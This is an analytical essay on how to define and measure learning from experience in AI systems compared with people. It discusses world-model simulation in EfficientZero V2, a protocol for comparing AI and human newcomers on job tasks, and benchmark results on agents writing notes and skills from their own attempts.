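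It is unclear whether the proof counts as learning under the functional definition, because that definition treats conscious thoughts as behaviour and a learner's own behaviour as part of its environment. One thought regularly following another could then be the regularity that changes what the mathematician does next. Anyone who finds this far-fetched has to attribute the change to years of earlier study, and can then no longer say that the mathematician learned something today.

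A chess player who plans a good move and then forgets the plan has solved one position, but would have to start over if it came up again. A player who remembers the plan and reuses it has learned under all three definitions, provided that Mitchell's "experience" includes one's own thinking and the functional definition's "environment" includes one's own thoughts. Both players might do the same thinking during the first game, so we can't classify that thinking without finding out what each player retained.

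A model that adapts to its input is learning by Mitchell's general wording. By the Encyclopedia of Mathematics definition, it is learning only if the input counts as part of the program's knowledge, because the weights stay the same. Deciding whether the input counts is the same choice as deciding whether an agent's file of notes is part of the agent.

The agent that stores nothing is an awkward case for Lombrozo's idea because it learns the same thing every morning. She does allow for something similar, though. She suggests that a system with very reliable memory may recall an answer, while one with less reliable memory reasons its way to the answer again. If both have plenty of time, an observer who sees only their answers can't tell them apart.

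The last column covers only learning by thinking. Lombrozo also counts learning from observation, so in her wider sense all five cases involve learning. That sense suits her purpose of showing what people and AI systems have in common, but Greenblatt can't use it to decide which successes to leave out. The other two definitions exclude some cases, but only after someone has decided what counts as experience or environment.

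### How a program practises inside its own model

These questions matter most for a learner with a lot of imagined experience, meaning situations it generates itself and learns from without acting in the world. Some reinforcement learning programs do this with a world model, a network that predicts what would happen after each possible action. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such program, which plays video games and controls simulated robots.

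EfficientZero V2 turns the current screen into a compact summary, called a state. Its world model takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and the reward. One network suggests promising actions, and another estimates a state's value, which is the total reward the program can expect from there on. After real play, training adjusts the weights so that the predicted rewards and states better match the ones that actually followed.

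Before it acts, the program picks several candidate actions and uses the world model to simulate the result of each. It drops the weaker candidates after a few simulations and uses the remaining simulations on the stronger ones. Training then makes the network that suggests actions more likely to propose the one that did best in similar states, so the program keeps the result of its planning, unlike the chess player who forgets.

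It also uses simulation to learn more from old experience. It returns to a state it visited earlier, simulates several continuations with its latest networks, and estimates the state's value from each one:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^H V(s_H)

The r's are predicted rewards, H is the number of simulated steps, and V(s_H) is the estimated value of the state in which the simulation stops. γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program simulates two steps, predicting rewards of 1 and 0 and ending in a state worth 10. The estimate is then 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. A second continuation, with rewards of 0 and 2 and a final state worth 5, gives 0 + 1.8 + 4.05 = 5.85. The program trains its value network towards the average of the two, about 7.5. It can repeat the calculation a thousand steps later with better networks, and doing so takes no extra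 play.

The accuracy of a simulation depends on the model that produces it. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error in these value estimates. The limit depends on the errors in the predicted states, rewards and values, and it falls to zero as the model becomes perfect. Early in training the model is still poor, so the program relies on rewards it actually received. Wang and colleagues also suspect that DreamerV3, another program, may simulate too far ahead at 15 steps, because its errors can accumulate.

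Imagined experience can't supply a fact about the world that is missing from both the learner's observations and its prior. The Wright brothers had to measure the lift of wings to find out what was wrong with the published figures. Years of calculating from those figures might not have shown them the error.

A learner can also build its model from other people's experience. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a program called Dreamer 4 learned to predict the game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised entirely inside its own predictions. It could obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, although it had never acted in the real game during training. It needed zero samples only in the narrowest sense, where a sample is one of the program's own actions in the game. Its designers gave it a large record of people doing the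 task, which amounts to 2,500 samples if each hour of play counts as one.

### Two hours of Atari

Wang and colleagues tested EfficientZero V2 on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows about two hours of real play on each of 26 games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score, they report a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The program did better than people on 15 of the games.

| Game | Random play | Human score | EfficientZero V2 | On the 0-to-1 human scale |
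|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571 | 99.8 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The published game scores give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, which differ slightly from the published averages. Either way, the program does a little better than people on a typical game. The mean is much higher than the median because of a few games, and without Breakout and Demon Attack it would be about 1.8.

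The program does worst where points are rare. Random play in Freeway scores nothing, so a program that starts with random moves may never score a point. Its model then has no example from which to learn to predict points, so more simulation won't help. This can't be a fixed limit of the method, though, because the original EfficientZero scored 21.8 on Freeway. A person who has seen a road before can probably guess that the chicken should cross it.

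A program can also get this far on so little play without simulation. BBF does so by using a larger network and training more often on each stored step. Its mean is 2.25, close to EfficientZero V2's, though its median is lower, at 0.92. DreamerV3, which does learn inside a world model, has a mean of 1.12 and a median of 0.49. Programs can therefore score very differently after two hours of play, depending on how they use their computing power.

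These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Botos and colleagues, where EfficientZero typically took about 25 times as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. The games and the versions of the program differ, but the criterion also matters. Botos and colleagues measured how soon a learner first succeeds, while Atari 100k measures how well it plays after two hours. By then, a program may have overtaken people who were far ahead of it in the first few minutes.

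### Whether imagined games should count

AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and the Japanese board game shogi by playing against itself, over 40 million games according to Byrnes. He imagines someone telling him that the program needed only 100 games with an external simulator to learn the rules, and that the other 39,999,900 might as well have been "in its head". Byrnes says he would find this interesting but would still care about the 40 million, because that number is important for understanding how such systems work.

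A comparison with people supports his point. At ten minutes a game and 16 hours a day, a person would need more than 1,100 years to imagine 40 million games, so nobody becomes a chess master that way. If we counted only the 100 external games, AlphaZero would look far more sample-efficient than any human player, even though it practises on a scale no person could.

Byrnes adds that people have to stop paying attention to their surroundings to play chess in their heads or go over an old memory, so their imagined experience replaces observation instead of adding to the total. Another commenter suggested that the brain might run simulations unconsciously, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than real time, but Byrnes did not find that plausible. If the commenter were right, a count of the games a person has played would leave out most of their practice too. Nobody knows how many such simulations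 a brain runs, if it runs any.

The reply to Byrnes is that the right count depends on which resource is scarce. If a robot breaks an expensive gripper every tenth time it drops something, its owner has good reason to want it to learn from few real attempts, but may not mind if it simulates a million more overnight. Byrnes accepts this and calls such methods helpful and important for problems with plenty of computing power and strictly limited data, but he thinks they are somewhat off the subject for comparing people with current AI.

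In some tasks, a real attempt takes fewer resources than an imagined one. Another comment under the same essay points out that when a language model learns to program, running the code often takes less compute and gives a more accurate result than having a large network predict what the code would do. AI developers then have little reason to replace real attempts with imagined ones. The comment acknowledges that some real tests are slow, such as training another large network, and that a good prediction could save a lot of time in those cases.

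AlphaZero is an odd case because its designers gave it the rules. The games it plays against itself and the games it imagines both take place inside a computer and follow the same rules exactly, so neither kind is more real than the other. The difference between real and imagined experience matters for a robot, whose model of the world may be wrong, but hardly at all for chess. It is fair to say that AlphaZero learned chess from almost no data and also that it needed 40 million games, and a reader would want to know both.

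### Information, computation and what remains

We can record how much information the learner received, how much computation it did, and what it retained, instead of deciding whether each activity is learning.

| Case | Information received | Computation | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna opens the lock | The note | A little arithmetic | The combination, if she remembers it |
| Ben opens the lock | The results of 235 tries | Almost none | The combination, if he remembers it |
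| A mathematician works out a proof | None | Weeks or months of thought | The theorem, and perhaps a useful method |
| An agent that stores nothing solves a problem | The problem, each time | The whole solution, each time | Nothing |
| AlphaZero learns chess | The rules | 40 million games | Its trained weights |
| EfficientZero V2 learns an Atari game | 100,000 steps of play | Simulations before each action and during training | Its trained weights |

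The 40 million games count as computation because a computer can generate any number of such games from the rules and a supply of random numbers, with no other information from outside. Byrnes can still use his number, and someone who wants to know how much contact with the world AlphaZero needed can use theirs.

Unlike Chollet's formula, the separation also distinguishes an engineer who derives a propeller from one who arrives with the drawings, because only the first has to do months of work. When someone succeeds at a task that nobody has attempted, the zero that puzzled Byrnes describes only the information they received from earlier attempts, and they may have done any amount of thinking.

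Researchers can hold the amount of real practice fixed and compare programs that do different amounts of simulation. Wang and colleagues did this with EfficientZero V2 and TD-MPC2 on 20 simulated robot tasks. The programs had similar average scores, 723 and 741 out of 1,000. But TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216 states for each decision and EfficientZero V2 only 32, so by that count TD-MPC2 does 288 times as much simulation. The two have about the same sample efficiency, and a sample count alone would not show this difference in simulation.

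More simulation can also improve performance without more data. Wang and colleagues let EfficientZero V2 run 8, 16 or 32 simulations per decision and found that running more helped on difficult tasks, such as getting a four-legged robot to walk. Even with 8, the program did better than an older search method with 50, so how a program uses computation can matter more than how much it uses.

Something similar happens with text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that training a language model on the same text up to four times improves it almost as much as training it on an equal amount of new text. Developers usually prefer new text because it costs them less. When text is repeated four times, the sample count is four times higher if we count the words the model processes instead of the words in the collection. If we recorded information and computation separately,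 we would report both counts.

Even if we record the quantities separately, we still have to decide where the learner ends. If an agent writes notes and reads them the next morning, the notes count as information it retained if we treat them as part of the agent, and as information it received if we don't. The amount of information also depends on the unit, since a 12-year-old has received far fewer words than a language model but more bits.

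We can easily count the computation a computer does, but it is very hard to do the same for a brain. We could measure time instead, but an hour of a mathematician's thought has little in common with an hour on a rack of processors. A count of the brain's computation would also have to include its unconscious computation, which is what Byrnes and the other commenter disagreed about.

Retention is a matter of degree. Someone may remember a phone number only long enough to dial it. A language model retains a new notation for as long as the example stays in its input, which may be a few seconds or a working day. Simon's "next time" could come a minute or a year later, and an agent that passes the test after a minute might fail it after a year.

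We also can't add the quantities up, or say what share of a success is due to each. Anna needed both the note and the arithmetic, so crediting 60% of her success to the note makes no more sense than crediting 60% of a rectangle's area to its width. The Wright brothers' wing measurements and their months of argument about propellers probably combined in the same way. Thinking can also determine which information a learner gets, as when EMPA made objects touch because it had not yet observed contact between their kinds.

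This approach lets us compare two learners without settling where learning ends and reasoning begins, a question it leaves open. We can describe what each learner received, how much work it did and what it kept. If two learners give the same answers, we can look for a difference by removing the earlier input and giving them a similar problem with very little time. An agent that has kept something useful should still do well, while one that has to reason everything out again will probably run out of time.

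## How to compare learning on the job with a human newcomer's

Greenblatt told Byrnes that we can compare how well an AI and a person learn from the same data. He included learning on the job but did not say how to measure it. Jobs suit this comparison because many consist of similar cases that arrive every day, and a newcomer's first months provide a human learning curve, which does not exist for a task no one has attempted.

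### Setting up the comparison

The job should consist of many separate cases, each with a result that someone can mark. Insurance claims would do, if the learner has to pay, reject or refer each claim to a specialist. The company's rules should be private, so that nobody has read them before starting. Researchers should also shuffle the cases, because a run of easy claims in the second month would look like learning. Some workplaces come close to shuffling cases in their normal work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied customer support staff at a software company that gives each chat to whoever is free.

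Both learners get the same manual and the same feedback after each case. The researchers have to fix the form of the feedback in advance, because a learner who hears why a decision was wrong gets more information than one who hears only that it was wrong. The markers also need to know the job. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, had people score fixes to its own software. Scores from the staff who maintain that code correlated at 88–91%, compared with only 50–60% for outside contractors.

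The researchers then record whether each decision is right. One learner's record is too noisy to show when the learner reached a criterion such as eight right out of ten. A clerk who is right 70% of the time will still get at least eight right in 38% of batches of ten. With thirty similar clerks, each batch of ten yields 300 decisions, and the average is typically off by only about 2 percentage points. Researchers can restart an AI from the same state thirty times, but hiring thirty new clerks is expensive.

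Improvement over time doesn't prove that experience caused it, since the later cases may be easier. To test this, the researchers run a no-experience control, in which they return the AI to its original state and give it only the later cases. They have to reset everything in which experience could persist. According to Jiang and colleagues, that can include the model's weights, its memory stores and its skill libraries (collections of reusable procedures). They leave the manual in place because the AI had it from the start. Since people can't be reset, the human control has to be a separate group of newcomers who begin with the later cases.

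Finally, the researchers test both learners, without feedback, on cases neither has seen. Some should be ordinary claims. Others should test transfer, for example claims under a new type of policy to which most of the old rules still apply. A learner that has only memorised what typical claims look like will do well on the ordinary claims and badly on those under the new policy.

### An invented example

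In this made-up example, a clerk starts at 40% correct, passes 70% after 40 cases and reaches 80% after 60. An AI starts at 70% and reaches 80% after 200. The last two rows of the table assume that accuracy rises in a straight line between these points and that the clerk stays at 80% after case 60.

| Comparison | Clerk | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases needed to reach 80% from the start | 60 | 200 | The clerk needs 3.3 times fewer |
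| Cases needed to get from 70% to 80% | 20 | 200 | The clerk needs 10 times fewer |
| Correct decisions in the first 60 cases | 37 | 43 | The AI is ahead |
| Correct decisions in the first 200 cases | 149 | 150 | Almost equal |

The ratio of 3.3 includes the cases the clerk used to learn things the AI already knew. The ratio of 10 leaves those out, but it assumes that both learners have the same things left to learn once they reach 70%, which may not be true. The AI might get every routine claim right and fail on those that depend on the company's habits, while the clerk's mistakes are spread across all kinds of claims.

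A company that needs only 60 claims settled should prefer the AI, even though the clerk learns faster by either ratio. The clerk starts making fewer mistakes than the AI at about case 45, but doesn't make up for the early mistakes until roughly case 200.

If the AI had started at 80%, it would have needed no cases to reach the criterion, and the ratio would be meaningless. The company would have a better system from the first day, but no evidence of how well it learns. Raising the criterion to 90% might help, if both learners can reach it.

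No single ratio can show all of this, so a report of such a test should give both full learning curves, including their starting levels.

The no-experience control can change the comparison again. Suppose an AI without the earlier experience gets 75% of the final cases right, and new clerks get 45%. The final cases are five points easier than the first ones, so experience accounts for 5 of the AI's 10 points of improvement and 35 of the clerk's 40.

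### How quickly people improve at work

Researchers have measured human learning curves at work for more than a century. Jovanovic (1995) traces their formal study to 1899, when the psychologists Bryan and Harter published their work on people learning to send and receive Morse code.

| Learners | Measure | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph operators | Productivity | 4 to 5 times the first month's level | 10 months |
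| Customer support staff | Problems solved per hour | From 1.8 to 2.5 | 8 to 10 months |
| Windshield installers | Windshields per day | About 1.5 to 1.7 times the first month's level | Up to a year |
| A car assembly plant | Defects per car | Down by more than 80% | 8 weeks |

The car plant figure comes from a study by Levitt, List and Syverson, as described by Chicago Booth. It measures a whole factory, so it can't be used as one newcomer's learning curve.

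Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 support staff, who answer technical questions from small businesses in chats that average about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what is wrong. At about two problems an hour, a full-time worker would solve roughly 3,000 while improving from 1.8 an hour to 2.5. That is a large number of samples for a 40% improvement, but problems solved per hour mostly measures speed. An AI that writes quickly could score well on it from the first day, regardless of what it had learned. The share of problems solved would be a better measure for comparing people with AI. That share was already 82% before the company introduced an AI assistant for its staff.

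Shaw and Lazear (2007), in *Tenure and Output*, used up to 19 months of records on 1,225 newly hired windshield installers at Safelite. They report that output was 53% higher after a year (62% for workers on hourly pay and 37% for workers paid by the windshield). The abstract of the published version, *Tenure and output* (2008), gives the same 53% increase, but after eight months.

These percentages appear to measure how far below their later output people started, not how much their output grew. In the regression behind the 62%, the logarithm of output is 0.964 lower in the first month than after a year. Since e^(−0.964) is 0.38, workers began at 38% of their later output, or 62% below it, and their output had to grow by a factor of 2.6 to reach it. That estimate is very imprecise. The table uses the factors from a regression on all the new hires together, which are 1.7 for those hired on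 hourly pay and 1.5 for those hired on piece rates.

Even when output is measured correctly, it reflects effort as well as learning. When Safelite moved its hourly workers to piece rates, their output rose by about 18%, which Shaw and Lazear attribute to effort. If the clerks in a comparison are badly paid, the AI may therefore look like a better learner.

A group's average output can also rise because slower workers leave. Suppose one installer fits two windshields a day and another fits four. If the slower one quits, the average rises from three to four, though nobody has learned anything. At Safelite, workers on hourly pay who left within six months had produced about a third less in their first month than those who stayed. Shaw and Lazear avoided this problem by following each worker over time. When they compared workers with different lengths of service, the learning curve was more than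 50% steeper. A study that compares an AI with human newcomers should likewise keep the early results of people who drop out, and follow individuals instead of averaging whoever is left.

The comparison has to last long enough to include most of the learning, and that time depends on the job. Weiss found that newly hired production workers improved quickly in their first few months but not noticeably after six. Support staff were still improving after six months.

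### Contractors and maintainers

The human baseline in METR's 2025 paper instead compares outsiders with insiders at one point in time. METR took five recent issues (requests for a fix or a change) from one of its own code repositories and split one issue in two. It recorded how long the maintainers took and asked outside contractors to try the same work. The maintainers then scored each result from 0 to 1. Only four issues have times for both groups, with a single contractor time for each.

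| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a "file not found" error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Change the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Half of the issue that METR split | 5 min | 69 min, on a slight variant | 14 | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

A score of 0.75 means the maintainers could accept the work despite small faults, and a score of 0.25 means it needed changes first. The ratio of 5.7 is too low because that contractor still had work to do after 113 minutes.

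METR attributes the gap to context, which it defines as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. A maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, know where to look in the code, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. People acquire this kind of knowledge on the job, and on these few issues it made the work 5 to 19 times faster.

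The gap roughly shows how much there is to learn, but not how many issues a contractor would have to work through to catch up. It is also a gap between different people, and some of the maintainers may have written the code themselves.

The choice between the two groups also affects how we judge AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that METR rates an AI by its time horizon, which is the time a professional needs for tasks that the AI completes half the time. Adding the comments is a 5-minute task if timed by the maintainers' work and a 93-minute task if timed by the contractor's. The 2024 model o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, so by the maintainers' times it should have managed most of the five issues that took them 20 minutes or less. It scored well on two and zero on the other three. METR concluded that time horizons may correspond better to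 the work of a person with little context. A time horizon therefore compares an AI with someone on their first day, and doesn't show which of them would be better by the fiftieth issue.

### What each learner already knows

In METR's test, the contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques, and asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data). The AI models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Choosing a clerk and an AI that both start at 70% would therefore match their scores on that set of cases but not their priors, because different gaps would account for their errors.

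Researchers can at least find out where the gaps are by testing both learners before and after they read the manual, with separate scores for general knowledge, the company's written rules and its unwritten habits. If the AI loses points only on unwritten habits, the fair comparison is with how quickly clerks learn those habits.

Newcomers also start with different priors. Safelite knew which of its new installers had fitted windshields before, but Shaw and Lazear did not, so some of the workers they counted as beginners had experience. They also found that some installers improved much faster than others. We would therefore learn little about people in general by comparing an AI with one gifted or slow clerk.

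### Colleagues who teach

Newcomers seldom learn only from the cases they handle. At the car plant, the second shift started seven weeks after the first, and its workers trained by watching the first shift for a week. At the software company, managers meet each member of the support staff weekly and might pass on the solution to a new bug or explain a change in tax law. A clerk who spends half an hour with an experienced colleague may benefit from hundreds of cases without handling them, and a count of the clerk's own cases would leave those out.

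The AI assistant gives some idea of how much advice can matter. It suggests replies while staff are talking to customers. The AI firm that supplied it adapted GPT-3 to the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. After two months, staff who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour, while others took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

Part of that difference comes from the assistant's help during a chat, which stops when the assistant is unavailable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated this help from what staff had learned by looking at outages, when the assistant was not working. Staff who had used it for some time still finished chats 15–25% faster than before they had it. The effect was small after one month of use and larger after three, as one would expect if staff were learning. Outages are rare, so these estimates are noisy, and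 the customers who wrote in during them may have had different problems than usual.

The simplest rule for a test of a clerk and an AI is to forbid outside help for both. But newcomers are good at getting help, and forbidding it may make the clerk learn unrealistically slowly. The alternative is to let both ask the same experienced person questions, and to record every question and answer as information received. The test would then measure how well each learner uses a teacher as well as how well it learns from cases.

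### Learners who choose, and learners who are fast

If both learners get the same cases, the comparison doesn't test how well they choose what to try next, a skill that mattered a lot for EMPA in its video games. At the software company, people who often followed the assistant's suggestions in their first month worked faster than before even when the assistant was down, while those who usually ignored the suggestions did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people who never try a new way of talking to customers don't find out how customers react to it. Those who followed the suggestions may also have been more eager to learn to begin with.

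If each learner chooses its own cases, though, the two no longer learn from the same data. To separate choosing from learning, researchers can let the clerk and the AI each pick 100 claims from a large pool, then give the clerk's list to a fresh copy of the AI and the AI's list to a new clerk. If the AI improves more from the clerk's list than from its own, its weakness is in choosing cases.

The comparison also depends on whether learning is measured per case or per day. If the clerk in the invented example settles 12 claims a day, 60 claims take a week, while the AI might get through its 200 in an afternoon. The clerk then learns faster per case, but the AI learns faster per day. An employer who pays for each mistake will care more about cases, and one with a deadline will care more about days. A company can also share one system's learning among many copies, but that doesn't change how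 many cases it took. The AI loses most of its speed advantage if feedback is slow. If nobody knows whether a rejection was right until the customer has had a month to appeal, both learners have to wait.

Times on short tasks can include a lot besides the work itself. METR watched recordings of 50 timed attempts by people it had hired to do its tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A newcomer who gets faster over the first few cases may mostly be getting used to the instructions and the submission process.

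### Cases that no newcomer has handled

The procedure requires a human learning curve for each kind of case, and even large workplaces don't have one for every kind. At the software company, half of all chats are about either payroll and taxes or account access, and 16 topics make up more than 90%. A new employee could go for months without seeing a particular topic outside those 16. An average over all chats therefore mainly reflects learning about common topics such as payroll and account access, and can hide a complete failure to learn about rare problems.

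People's failures at a task are hard to interpret. METR collected about 460 human attempts at one of its sets of tasks and used 286 successful ones to work out how long the tasks take people. Where nobody had succeeded, it estimated the time, partly from similar tasks. It left out the failures because many seemed to have little to do with difficulty. Some people lacked the expertise, and the pay encouraged others to guess or give up early and move on to the next task. When METR calculated a time horizon for people using its method for AI, the result was about an hour and a half, although it paid them to work for up to eight hours on each task. A researcher who assumed those failures showed how hard the tasks were would set a very low human baseline.

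When no human learning curve is available for comparison, researchers may be able to record one after a change in the rules. On the day a new tax law takes effect, nobody has handled a case under it, so veterans, newcomers and an AI all start with zero samples, though the veterans know much more about tax in general. Researchers who have prepared can record how all three improve over the following weeks. They have to start on the first day, before the first people to work out the answers tell everyone else.

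This comparison works only because the new law produces many similar cases. If a claim is the only one of its kind, there is no later case that could test whether the clerk or the AI learned anything from it.

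## What tests of learning from experience have found

Several research groups have tested whether AI systems get better at a kind of work by doing it. In most of these tests, a language model attempts some tasks, and it or another model writes notes on the lessons from them. The researchers then compare the model's scores with and without the notes. Its weights don't change, so only the notes carry over, and the model without them can serve as the no-experience control.

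A model may score better with notes for several reasons. The notes may explain how to do the test tasks themselves. The notes may have been written by a person or a stronger model. Or the model may have learned something from its own attempts that also helps with new tasks. A newcomer at work benefits in all of these ways, but only the last would show that an AI can learn a job from its own experience.

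### Twenty Questions

The oldest of these tests is the only one with human learners. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 two word games. In Twenty Questions, a model must identify one of 157 listed words by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions, which another copy of the model answers. In Who Is Undercover, all players get the same secret word except one, who gets a related word. They take turns giving clues, then vote on who is the odd one out.

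Each model played five rounds, reflected on the results and condensed everything into a strategy of about 250 tokens. It then played 32 more rounds with that strategy. Any written strategy might help, even one not based on experience, so the researchers also tested strategies that the models wrote from the rules alone.

| Game and model | No strategy | From the rules | From rules and experience | Written by a person |
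|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, GPT-4o | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.271 |
| Twenty Questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.264 | 0.137 | 0.281 | 0.262 |
| Twenty Questions, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.264 | 0.203 | 0.275 | 0.276 |
| Undercover, GPT-4o | 16% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| Undercover, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 31% | 16% | 34% |
| Undercover, DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 13% | 28% | 41% |

The Twenty Questions score depends on how early the model names the word. By the usual formula for this measure, naming it on question k scores 1/log₂(k + 1). A model scores 0.23 for naming the word on question 20 and 0.32 for naming it on question 8, about the best a player can do by halving the list each time. GPT-4o's improvement from 0.242 to 0.256 is like naming the word on question 14 instead of question 16 or 17.

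The improvements in Undercover could easily be luck. Claude won four of 32 games without a strategy and five with a strategy based on experience, so its reported improvement of 25% is one extra win. It won ten with the strategy it wrote from the rules alone. On a set of competition mathematics problems, experience helped none of the models and lowered the scores of two.

Wang and colleagues then let the models keep updating their strategies over 50 rounds of Twenty Questions. Claude's advantage over a copy without experience was clearest in the first five rounds and later shrank. GPT-4o gained little, and DeepSeek-V3 got worse after five rounds.

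Eight undergraduate and doctoral students played 20 rounds of the same game. All of them averaged a higher score than Claude, the best of the models, and those with the steadiest scores came close to the best possible result. The researchers saw people improve after a single game and concluded that people learn faster.

Eight students are too few to show how people in general compare with Claude. Even if only 69% of such students were better than Claude, all eight in a group would beat it about one time in 20. The average over 20 rounds also reflects both starting skill and learning, so a student who already knew good opening questions could beat Claude without learning anything. The students did not play Undercover, so there is no human result for that game.

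The reasoning models did no better with experience. In Undercover, o1 won 30% of its games without a strategy, 20% with its own and 40% with a human one. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 25% to zero with its own strategy, and a Claude model stayed at 10%. All these rates are multiples of 5%, so they may come from as few as 20 games, in which case o1 lost only two more games with its own strategy than without one. But reasoning doesn't generally prevent a model from using experience, since reasoning greatly helped a later DeepSeek model in the video games of Botos and colleagues.

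### A simulated first day at work

In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) built Trainee-Bench, a test in which an AI agent works as an intern at a simulated company. The agent gets two to six tasks, such as auditing transactions, attending a meeting or planning an advertising campaign. The instructions leave out facts it needs, such as passwords, so it has to search files or ask simulated colleagues for them. A program fills 181 task templates with random names, files and numbers, so an agent can't succeed by memorising answers.

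For the learning test, the researchers ran 50 scenarios over two simulated days. After the first day, the agent found out which checkpoints it had missed and wrote notes for the second day, which had the same kinds of task in the same order but with new details.

| Model | Tasks | Day 1 score | Day 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | All | 0.42 | 0.36 |
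| DeepSeek-R1 | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Experience seems to have made both models slightly worse overall. Fu and colleagues found that the notes covered the specific checkpoints an agent had missed, but on the second day it often failed at different ones. On easy tasks the agent made few mistakes, so it had few notes, and those may have misled it. However, the study didn't test agents without experience on the second day, so harder details could also explain the lower scores.

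The researchers also gave GPT-4o human-written hints for some of the hard tasks. Its score rose from 0.24 to 0.83, whereas repeated rounds of its own notes added only 0.04. GPT-4o could evidently do most of this work once told how to approach it, but it didn't find the approach itself. Both models in the learning test are old, and each completed only 13% of tasks in the main benchmark, compared with 45% for GLM-5. A stronger model might write more useful notes.

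### Skills that agents write for themselves

Several newer systems store what an agent has learned as "skills". A skill is a folder containing written instructions for a type of task, and sometimes scripts. The agent sees a list of skill names and short descriptions, and opens a skill when it looks relevant.

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for AI systems to write such skills, using 20 tasks based on real work. Every method gave better results than using no skills, but none was best across all tasks and models, and stronger models did not reliably write better skills. The skills helped much more with tasks that follow a clear, repeatable procedure than with open-ended ones.

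In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark with their own agent and several others. All the agents used GPT-5.5, so they differed only in the software around the model. The 20 tasks came in 100 versions, and each agent tried each version once.

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote | Skills people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 43% | 48% | 72% |
| Codex | 39% | 40% | 68% |
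| Claude Code | 33% | 37% | 63% |

With only 100 attempts, a difference of five percentage points may be chance, but one of 29 points is not. The scoring puts the agents' own skills at some disadvantage, because it counts a version as a failure if the agent produced no skill for it. Even so, all three agents gained far more from reading instructions written by people than from their own experience.

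On another benchmark, SkillsBench, MUSE-Autoskill scored 47% without skills, 53% with its own and 60% with human-written ones. On the 47 of 75 tasks for which it managed to write skills, it scored 75% without skills, 85% with its own and 81% with human-written ones.

We can also use the averages to work out the agent's scores on the other 28 tasks. Without skills, its total over all 75 tasks equals its total on the 47, so it must have scored zero on the rest. With human skills, it scored about 24% on them. The agent wrote each of its own skills from a successful run, so those skills made it more reliable at tasks it could already do. The human skills also let it do some tasks that it otherwise could not.

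The agent then used each skill on the task it came from, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate the gain. They inspected the 50 skill packages the agent had written and found no stored answers, but some contained file names or number ranges from the original run. Such details can make the agent fail when conditions change. On a heating and cooling task, its success rate fell from 80% to 20% because its skill repeated a calibration that had worked once but often failed with new measurements.

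### Skills from a stronger model

In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) separate the model that gains the experience from the models that use it. They work for Zep AI, which sells the system they tested.

The system records each attempt as a trace of what the agent did, what its tools returned and how the attempt ended. A trace can support a new skill only if a test program, an authorised person or another outside system has confirmed the result, and the agent's own claim of success does not count.

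A language model then reads the confirmed successes and drafts a skill, citing the recorded event behind each claim. The draft can include warnings from failed attempts, but not steps. The model replaces names and account numbers with placeholders so that the procedure can apply to other cases. A separate check looks for private details and for malicious instructions that may have come through a tool. Another model call compares each claim with the events cited for it, and ordinary software checks that those events exist.

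Claude Opus 5.5 produced the traces for the three main benchmarks at its maximum reasoning effort. Three cheaper models then did the same tasks with and without the skills. τ³-bench has 97 tasks in which an agent serves simulated bank customers, AppWorld has 147 tasks that require writing code to operate simulated apps, and EnterpriseOps-Gym has 625 office tasks governed by written company policies.

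Skills raised the success rate by 4.5 to 18.8 points in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark. To test whether more reasoning could replace skills, one can compare a model that has skills at low effort with the same model without skills at maximum effort.

| Benchmark and model | Low effort, no skills | Low effort, skills | Maximum effort, no skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³, GPT-6 Luna | 13.1% | 21.6% | 38.9% |
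| τ³, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19.1% | 28.9% | 43.3% |
| τ³, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.0% | 50.8% | 46.4% |
| AppWorld, GPT-6 Luna | 68.5% | 87.3% | 91.4% |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 92.7% |
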